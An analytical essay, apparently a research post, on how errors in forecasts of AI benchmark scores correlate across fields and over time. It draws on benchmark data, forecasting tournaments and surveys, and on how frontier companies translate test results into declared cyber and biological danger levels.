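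The figure of 0.4 is also uncertain. The scatter of models around the fitted curve gives a first estimate, but it combines measurement noise with lasting differences between companies. A forecaster may know about those differences in advance, and the frontier score depends only on the best-performing company.

Scores from another thousand models would make the slopes more precise, but they would do little to identify the right row if all the models came out in the same year. That year's surprise would affect all of them, just as a national polling error affects the polls in all fifty states.

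## Whether the correlations hold over time

A forecaster who uses a correlation measured across today's models has to assume that it will still hold for next year's. Benchmark records now go back far enough for a rough check of this assumption. They also include several times when progress seemed to change speed, which are the closest thing in the data to the shared shocks that worry the planner.

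### One general component in four periods

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. "G" is the general component, named after the *g* that psychologists extract from human test scores. More than half the scores are missing, so the comparison over time uses the 22 models with scores on four older benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition maths) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Krakauer split these models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis on each.

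| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, the general component peaked while every company was scaling up the same recipe, and weakened as companies began to specialise. In the last period, after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, a large second component appeared. Krakauer suggests it separates tests that reward a long search for an answer, such as MATH, from tests that reward broad recall, such as MMLU.

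The samples are far too small to support that interpretation. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain about 72% of the variance on average in a sample of three models, and about 60% in a sample of four. The observed 79% and 64% are barely above those levels.

A permutation analysis in the paper's appendix supports much the same conclusion. Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation, and kept a component only if it was larger than 95% of its shuffled counterparts. Only the first component passed in any of the seven tests, and it passed in all of them. The tests covered the pooled models and the two middle periods. With seven models, the first component needed to explain more than 64% of the variance to pass. It explained only 64% in the last period, which had just four models. Krakauer could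 not run the test on that period and describes the split there as suggestive.

The remaining change is the fall from 92% to 80% between the middle periods. Krakauer considers it real because models released within a few months of each other share little time trend, but doesn't test the difference itself. For a single pair of benchmarks, a fall in correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 between samples of eight and seven models is less than one standard error. Averaging over six pairs reduces the standard error only a little, because the same few models are in all of them.

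Removing the time trend gives a sturdier result. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then correlated the residuals. Across the 19 models with scores on the four benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So models that score above the trend for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others. This is closer to a correlation of forecast errors than the correlation of raw scores is, though a forecaster would not have known the slope of the line in advance. A straight line also fits an S-curve poorly, so some of the remaining correlation may still come from time.

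I would not build anything on the paper's evidence of trade-offs between skills.

After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, removing it forces the average correlation to about −1/4, because what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. The negative average therefore doesn't support Krakauer's conclusion that a model gains one skill partly at the expense of another. A forecaster who copied these correlations into a joint forecast would repeat the mistake that Gelman suspected in FiveThirtyEight's treatment of Washington and Mississippi.

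### How an old covariance matrix misleads

Correlations between forecast errors can change even when the general component stays the same size. Suppose general surprises have a variance of 0.7 and each field's own surprises have a variance of 0.3, so ρ is 0.7. Developers then adopt a training method that works very well in some fields and hardly at all in others, and nobody can predict which. This raises the variance of each field's own surprises to 1.6, and ρ falls to 0.7 / 2.3, or about 0.3. Suppose a planner gives each of three fields a 20% chance of crossing its threshold. Using the old correlation matrix, the planner would put the chance of all three crossing at 8.0% instead of 2.9%, and the chance of at least one crossing at 34% instead of 43%.

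As the last section noted, ceiling effects can look like such a change. For example, two benchmarks might measure exactly the same skill. If differences in skill spread the models' scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 2 points on each test, the correlation is 100/104, or 0.96. If most models are near the ceiling a few years later, and skill spreads their scores by only 2 points, the correlation falls to 4/8, or 0.5. Krakauer's fitted curves level off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, so this may have happened in the later periods.

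When scores reach a test's ceiling, evaluators replace it with a harder test, which may measure different skills. An analyst who compares the old matrix with the new one then can't tell whether the models changed or the tests did. When Krakauer kept the same four benchmarks and added the models one at a time, the first component's share stayed above 90% and its weights hardly moved. With GPQA Diamond included, adding DeepSeek V3 turned the weights by 6.4 degrees, a change Krakauer calls "The Great Rotation". The weights before and after still have a cosine similarity of 0.994, so they rank models almost identically. Dropping DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the weights by 5.6 degrees, so a single unusual model accounts for most of the change.

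An analyst can guard against both problems by using the same benchmarks in each period, leaving out any that most models have nearly mastered, and comparing samples of similar size, though few benchmarks last long enough for this.

### Capability indices for single fields

Epoch AI tracks capability in one field as the tests change by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general ECI, then re-estimating each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. Suppose a maths benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, and a model with a general ECI of 155 scores 62% on it instead of the expected 50%. On that test, the model performs like one with an ECI of 160. For each estimate, Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in the field on which the model scores between 5% and 95%.

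The general index has too few cyber benchmarks to estimate a Cyber ECI, so Epoch AI added 34 more and refitted the whole collection with an older version of its method. It then estimated the Cyber ECI in the usual way. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI. A later section covers that model's jump in cyber capability. The published general ECI values come from a different fit, so small gaps between a model's general and cyber scores may be due to the method.

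The gaps show how long a company's strengths and weaknesses last. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Anthropic's models have scored above their general level in software engineering in most generations, including recent ones. They scored below it in maths, but that gap may be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general ECI in maths, closer than earlier models. Both results match the "Claudiness" component in the last section, but only the software advantage has clearly lasted.

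These indices can't show whether one field is growing faster than another over the long run. Suppose every company's models improved twice as fast in maths as in everything else. Maths scores would climb steeply with general capability, so the general fit would give the maths benchmarks steep slopes. Estimating maths capability with those slopes would turn the fast rise in scores back into an ordinary rise in ECI. Epoch AI warns that all its field indices therefore rise at the same overall pace, though they can still show a one-off jump or one company's move from below its general level to above it. This is a serious gap for the planner, because a sustained surge in cyber capability across the whole industry is the sort of domain shock that matters, and the Cyber ECI would mostly hide it.

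### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting a line with one bend to the capabilities of record-setting models. The bend came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they required to count as an acceleration. When they ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, they got a false detection 38% of the time on average, so even a clear detection would have been moderate evidence.

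The timing is odd, because the first reasoning models came out five months later. This may be because the fitted line can bend but not jump, so it has to start climbing earlier to fit a sudden jump in September.

A single index can't show whether the benchmarks moved together, because its formula assumes that they do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures. Progress sped up on three: the ECI, the time horizon estimated by METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), and an index of maths tests. On these three, a separate line for reasoning models fit best, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as that for other models. The fourth, built from WeirdML, stayed on a single straight line.

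Epoch AI notes that the three measures focus heavily on programming and maths, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on that setting. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a modest change would be hard to see. The 2024 acceleration therefore affected maths and coding together, but planners should not assume that it reached laboratory biology, which remains an open question.

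The companies may not have shared the acceleration either. In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun two years earlier, that only OpenAI sped up in 2024. In this account, OpenAI overtook its rivals and so determined how fast the frontier advanced, while Anthropic sped up in late 2025. Forecasts of frontier scores would still have correlated errors, because one company's improvement can raise the record on many benchmarks. But the timing of an acceleration would depend on when each company adopts a method, and a slow company catching up can look like a new breakthrough.

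### The records of 2026

According to Epoch AI, the record ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The records from the first half of 2026 fit that trend. The record rose by 6.6 points from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, an annual pace of 18, and then Claude Fable 5 added only 0.8 by June. Each estimate has a 90% interval about six points wide, so neither the faster rise nor the slower one means much.

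Anthropic's own results look more like an acceleration. In Epoch AI's data, the company's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5. But most of the apparent change comes from Fable 5 alone. If we stop at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, the later pace is only 16 points a year.

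METR reached a similar estimate with Anthropic's cooperation. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the figure, which comes from an index of benchmark scores called AECI, and says that METR was unsure of the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the published graph and found that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well.

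The forecast depends on whether scores made a one-off jump or AI assistance has sped up research. After a one-off jump, the forecaster should raise next year's level and keep the old slope. If research has sped up, the forecaster should raise the slope too, because errors from using the old slope would keep growing in every field that the research helps.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of evidence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it receives any further training. The usual form is log-perplexity:

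log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed log-perplexity for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word), and lower values mean better prediction. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

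Benchmark scores did not change trend at the same point. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note that tries to explain why neither the ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, breaks its trend. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that the capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so a benchmark index might also miss part of a real acceleration.

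Loss and benchmark scores had already diverged in the opposite direction. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out that stage of training. A forecaster who watched only loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024.

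The bend also has more mundane possible explanations. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and notes that the held-out sample is small. A catch-up seems more likely than an artefact because it fits the long flat stretch before 2026. Either way, the data cover only one company and one kind of text.

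Later training in every field starts from the base model, so a large fall in the base model's loss is a reason to expect surprises across fields at once. Forecasters who see such a fall should widen their range for general capability, but they have no good basis for saying how many points it will add to cyber or biology scores.

### How long a surprise lasts

The forecaster can represent persistence with a number φ (phi), the fraction of a field's deviation from the general trend that remains a year later:

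next year's deviation = φ × this year's deviation + a new surprise

When cyber is four ECI points above the general level, the forecaster expects next year's gap to be two points if φ is 0.5 and four points if φ is 1.

A general surprise in the level of scores should count as permanent, because the frontier score is a record and never falls. The faster pace after September 2024 also lasted at least until June 2026, when the record was within two points of a line that starts at the first reasoning model and rises 14 points a year. This is a single episode, so it justifies using the recent pace as the central forecast while leaving room for another change in pace.

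For single fields, the evidence ranges from substantial fading to none. Anthropic's software advantage suggests little fading (φ near 1), while its shrinking maths gap suggests a lower φ. Both are deviations of one company, though, and the frontier in a field can stay the same when another company takes the lead. WeirdML scores did not follow the 2024 acceleration, which suggests that a whole type of task can fall further behind for more than a year.

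The choice of φ affects the joint forecast even if all the yearly shocks keep the same size. Suppose general and field-specific surprises have equal variance each year, general surprises are permanent, and every new surprise is independent of the earlier ones. The correlation between two fields' forecast errors is then:

| Years ahead | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
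| 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

When field-specific surprises fade, general surprises cause most of the error in long-range forecasts, and the fields become more likely to cross their thresholds together. A planner can mostly ignore φ when looking one year ahead, but a five-year forecast is worth running with φ at 0.5 and again at 1. In both runs, the marginal forecasts should include any gap the forecaster can already see, such as Claude's advantage in software, because only a change in that gap would be a surprise.

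## When forecasts of several benchmarks missed together

Scored forecasts are the most direct evidence on how forecast errors move together, because the error of each one is known. An early set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. About half were superforecasters, who have proven records in short-range forecasting contests, and the rest were subject experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

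### Three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI did better than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. It gives the probabilities each group assigned to "the achieved outcomes". The last two rows below are calculated from those probabilities.

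| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| All three, if errors are independent | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| All three, if ρ = 0.7 | 12% | 3% |

The chance of any exact score is close to zero, so these percentages must refer to a range of scores, most naturally the score reached or anything higher. The MATH forecasts fit that reading. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the experts' median for 2024 was 80% and that they gave a 5% chance to scores above 95%. A 21.4% chance would then correspond to a score in the high eighties.

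On this reading, a result exactly at the median gets a probability of 50%, and three such results multiply to one in eight. A product of several percentages therefore looks alarming even when the forecasts were good. If forecasts are well calibrated and their errors are independent, the chance that three such percentages multiply to x or less is:

x × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln(x)

For the experts' 2.3%, this calculation gives 28%, so misses like theirs would be unremarkable even without a shared shock. For the superforecasters' 0.13%, it gives 4%, which is harder to attribute to bad luck. The superforecasters' three misses are about 23 times as likely under the one-factor model with ρ = 0.7 as under independence, because one large general surprise is enough to produce all three.

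Another explanation is that the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. A constant bias like this also pushes every error in the same direction, but forecasters would correct it by moving their central forecasts, not by raising ρ. Three results from one tournament are too few to distinguish constant bias from correlated errors.

If the forecasters had a bias toward underestimating progress, it applied to AI and not to technology in general. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least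 thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

### One model behind two records

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began commissioning yearly forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. In the first year, both scores were far above the predicted range. On MATH, the forecast was 12.7% and the best model scored 50.3%.

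A year later, in June 2023, GPT-4 held the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with further training on maths problems held the MATH record, at 69.6%. The forecast errors did not all go the same way, even though both results depended on GPT-4. Hypermind's forecast was far too low on MMLU and about right on MATH. Steinhardt's own forecasts, registered the previous July, were slightly too high on MATH (the result fell at the 41st percentile) and slightly too low on MMLU (the 66th). Steinhardt had expected larger models and better training methods, so the forecasts already accounted for much of GPT-4's performance.

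*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress in the 2021–2023 experiment. That summary fits the first year well, but in the second year Steinhardt and the public forecasting site Metaculus did reasonably well on both benchmarks, including MMLU, where Hypermind was far off.

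### Five benchmarks in 2025

The AI Digest survey gives a cleaner test because the same people forecast five benchmarks for the same date. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, forecasting the best score on each benchmark by the end of 2025.

Two of the tests are new here. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has several hundred everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from receipts. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research problems, doesn't use percentages. It gives 0 for the starting code and 1 for a strong human solution, so scores can exceed 1. Epoch AI published the results:

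| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | (not a percentage) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

All five scores rose a great deal, and the four reported as percentages gained between 1.2 and 3.5 logits. The forecast errors differed more, with Cybench and OSWorld scoring higher than forecast, SWE-bench Verified scoring lower, and the other two almost exactly matching the forecast. The SWE-bench Verified forecast missed by 7 percentage points and the OSWorld forecast by 13, but in logits the two errors were almost the same size.

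The 2025 errors are weak evidence against a strong shared shock. The four logit errors average +0.27, with a standard error of 0.34 if they are independent, so any general surprise that year was too small to distinguish from zero. All five errors would have mixed signs 94% of the time if they were independent, and still two-thirds of the time if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. Based on the sizes of the four logit errors, with the overall error size fitted separately under each assumption, independence fits about 2.3 times as well as ρ = 0.7, so a forecaster who began with a firm belief in ρ = 0.7 should lower that estimate slightly.

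The separate misses also have explanations specific to each benchmark. Respondents saw a Cybench starting score of 35%, although the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If they had added the same gain in logits to the correct starting score, their forecast would have been 71%, and the error would have fallen from 1.03 to 0.61 logits. Many respondents also thought that developers would avoid publishing high cyber scores. Both mistakes were unrelated to how fast AI was improving.

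The OSWorld result is uncertain for a different reason. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI's analysis first gave the result as 66.3%, which would have halved the error. On RE-Bench, the score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks another model might have done better on a full run. With forecast errors of this size, measurement problems can easily change whether a forecast appears too high or too low.

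### The announcement in the middle of the survey

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Pooling the two groups happened to give a combined forecast of 40%, which makes FrontierMath look like the survey's best forecast even though neither group's median was that accurate.

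Forecasts after the announcement were generally higher on the other benchmarks too. Respondents evidently treated o3 as news about AI in general, much as in the one-factor model. o3 was a large surprise for someone who answered in early December, but someone who answered in January had already included it in their central forecast, so it could no longer cause an error.

Not all the early forecasts were too low. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and finished third, answered a week before the announcement, without knowing about o3, and later reviewed the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's forecasts were too low for FrontierMath but too high for nearly every other benchmark.

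### The same survey's danger levels

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its published risk level in each of four categories during 2025. These questions are much closer to what the planner wants to know than any benchmark score.

| Category | Change | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
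| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

All three levels that OpenAI kept tracking went up. If the forecasts were independent, the chance of that would be their product, 12%. With ρ = 0.7 it is about 26%, close to the maximum possible of 30%, which is the forecast for the least likely of the three. The result is therefore 2.2 times as likely under ρ = 0.7 as under independence, which almost exactly cancels the benchmarks' evidence for independence. The two calculations needn't share the same ρ, since a company's decision to raise a level adds its own sources of error, but they should be quoted together.

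The biology increase surprised respondents. According to Epoch AI, many argued that models would struggle to devise truly novel threats, and they were apparently right. But the level could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how likely that was. None of the five benchmarks covered biology. The other results would not have helped much, because a forecaster who learned that RE-Bench and FrontierMath scores were close to predictions would have had no reason to raise the 30% forecast.

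The cyber and autonomy levels rose within about three months of the survey's close, with OpenAI's Deep Research and o3-mini. The biology question nearly went without an answer. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the question ambiguous because the new version tracked biology differently. The organisers eventually resolved it as yes. Had they kept to their first view, the record would show two expected increases and no surprise. (How a company decides that a model has reached a level is the subject of the next section.)

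### The 2026 forecasts so far

The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a survey, open until 25 January, on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The survey's questions resolve at the end of the year, but some answers are already visible.

One forecasting question was what the year's highest ECI would be. An error on this question measures the general surprise more directly than an error on any one benchmark, because the index averages out much of what is peculiar to each test. Around the start of the year, when the record was 154, Cotra's median forecast was 169. In November, with several weeks of the year left, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above Cotra's forecast.

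Cotra's other forecasts also look too low. An ECI of 169 implied a score of about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, which Cotra lowered to 80% because progress tends to slow near the top of a test. Models had reached 94% by September, 1.4 logits above the forecast. Cotra also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Benchmark scores were mostly below Cotra's forecasts in 2025 but are turning out to be above them in 2026.

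Later forecasters had an easier job. By April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market that copies the survey question, had seen several months of new models, and their odds implied a median of about 174.

Forecasts made with a few months' more information were not always better. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a record of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

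### Todd's scoring of eighteen months

The broadest recent tally is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), which compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public with what happened between early 2025 and October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

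Todd's own formal forecasts, made for the same panel from August 2025, missed low on two benchmarks at once:

| Benchmark | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The FrontierMath error is 3.5 logits, more than three times the largest error in the 2025 survey. LiveCodeBench Pro was already 1.3 logits above the forecast with a year to go. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks. Todd's forecast of six hours for the 80% time horizon still looked on track in October, while most panellists had expected about three.

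Todd gives two reasons for the early misses, and both would affect many benchmarks together. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued. Todd had also not fully appreciated that, when scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes in late 2025, and the forecasts improved. Some of the correlation between errors therefore came from the forecasting method, and a forecaster can remove that part without knowing more about the future of AI.

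The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly from expecting a wide gap between hard exercises with known answers and original work.

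The dozen missed forecasts on Todd's list shouldn't be counted as independent. FrontierMath, open problems and competitive programming all depend on the kind of reasoning that developers trained hardest, and revenue depends on how good the models are. The count should also include forecasts that were right. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

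### How many shared shocks have we seen?

Five benchmarks in one year give five forecast errors but only one draw of the shock they share. More benchmarks would measure that draw more precisely. With errors as scattered as those of 2025, a hundred benchmarks would cut the standard error of the average from 0.34 to 0.07, but they would give no evidence about whether 2027 will be close to forecast, as 2025 was.

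Suppose a forecaster could observe each year's shared shock exactly, and the shocks were independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The forecaster wants the standard deviation of that curve. The 90% confidence interval, as a multiple of the typical shock observed so far, would be:

| Years observed | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

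A single year with a small shock is compatible with shocks sixteen times as large. The tournament, the 2025 survey and the 2026 results might count as three draws, but that is generous because they used different forecasters and benchmarks, and the tournament's forecasts were for two years ahead while the surveys' were for about one. Todd's eighteen months overlap with both surveys, so adding them as a fourth draw would count the same surprises twice.

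The misses so far don't look centred on zero. Forecasts were too low in Steinhardt's first year, in the 2022 tournament and in most of Todd's tally, and about right in the 2025 survey. AI forecasters, unlike election forecasters, may therefore have a lasting bias that can be corrected for, but the 2025 survey is a reason not to assume that every group of forecasters shares it.

### Many forecasters, one mistake

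In August 2025, most of the panel that Todd joined expected a score below 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Seven months earlier, AI Digest's respondents had given a median forecast of 40% on the same benchmark for the end of 2025, and they were right. AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half its respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. People within each group leaned the same way, so having many respondents did not prevent a shared error.

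Errors shared across forecasters differ from errors shared across benchmarks, and either can occur without the other. The out-of-date Cybench score misled hundreds of people about one benchmark. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% by 2024, because they had missed Minerva, a Google model that had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. By contrast, Todd's habit of splitting the difference between two trends lowered one person's forecasts on many benchmarks.

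Taking the median of a crowd's forecasts removes the errors that people make independently. In the tournament, medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but they still did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Agreement among forecasters is also poor evidence of accuracy, as the panel's three nearly identical forecasts of the time horizon show.

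The same caution applies to the 2025 survey's 80% intervals. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of them contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. But all 149 usable intervals for RE-Bench were checked against the same result, which happened to be near the middle of the forecasts. If it had been far from the middle, most of the intervals would have missed together.

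A planner can still learn something about dependence from disagreement within a crowd. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most questions were positively correlated across respondents, so people who expected high scores on one benchmark tended to expect them on others. Suppose half of a crowd gives each of three crossings a 40% chance and the other half gives each a 2% chance. Everyone treats the three as independent. The average for each crossing is 21%. Multiplying the averages gives a 0.9% chance of all three, but averaging each person's own joint forecast gives 3.2%. A survey that publishes only the median for each question loses that information. Asking every respondent for the chance that all three happen would preserve it.

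## How benchmark scores relate to declared danger levels

The planner can't use a forecast of next year's scores to determine whether a model will cross a danger threshold, because companies describe their thresholds in words. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

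Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, which correspond roughly to OpenAI's High and Critical. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

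### From test results to a declared level

OpenAI connects scores to levels through "indicative thresholds", scores that count as a sign of danger without settling the matter. For High in biology, these are mostly the score that an expert at the 80th percentile would get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four such tests:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
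|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Under this rule, Astra passed three of the four, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. If refusals counted as wrong, Astra would have passed only two.

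The Critical level takes more guesswork. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts before setting indicative thresholds for three new tests of biological design, and it describes the thresholds as difficult to set. Astra passed none of the three tests.

In judging Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI also relied on its own experts, who had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without technical guidance. Astra broke into a browser build that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release 12 hours later. It broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and another company with the same results could reasonably have decided not to declare that level.

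Anthropic puts more weight on trials with people. More than a dozen experts graded Mythos Preview's help with weapons development from 0 to 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1, and would treat a grade of 4 from a third of the experts as a sign of CB-2. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. In another trial, biologists with PhDs used the model to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Anthropic concluded that it was hard to be confident either way about CB-1, and applied the safeguards anyway.

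### What the companies have declared

A company can therefore declare a level because it thinks a model has reached that level, or because it can't rule this out. The table includes both kinds of declaration. A dash means the listed assessment adds nothing for that field.

| Date | Company and model | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Lower level not ruled out | No threshold | – |
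| By end of 2025 | OpenAI | High | – | – |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, first model treated as High in cyber | – | High | – |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | – | No threshold | Not crossed, but harder to rule out |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 safeguards applied; CB-2 not crossed | No threshold; release restricted | Not crossed, with less confidence than before |
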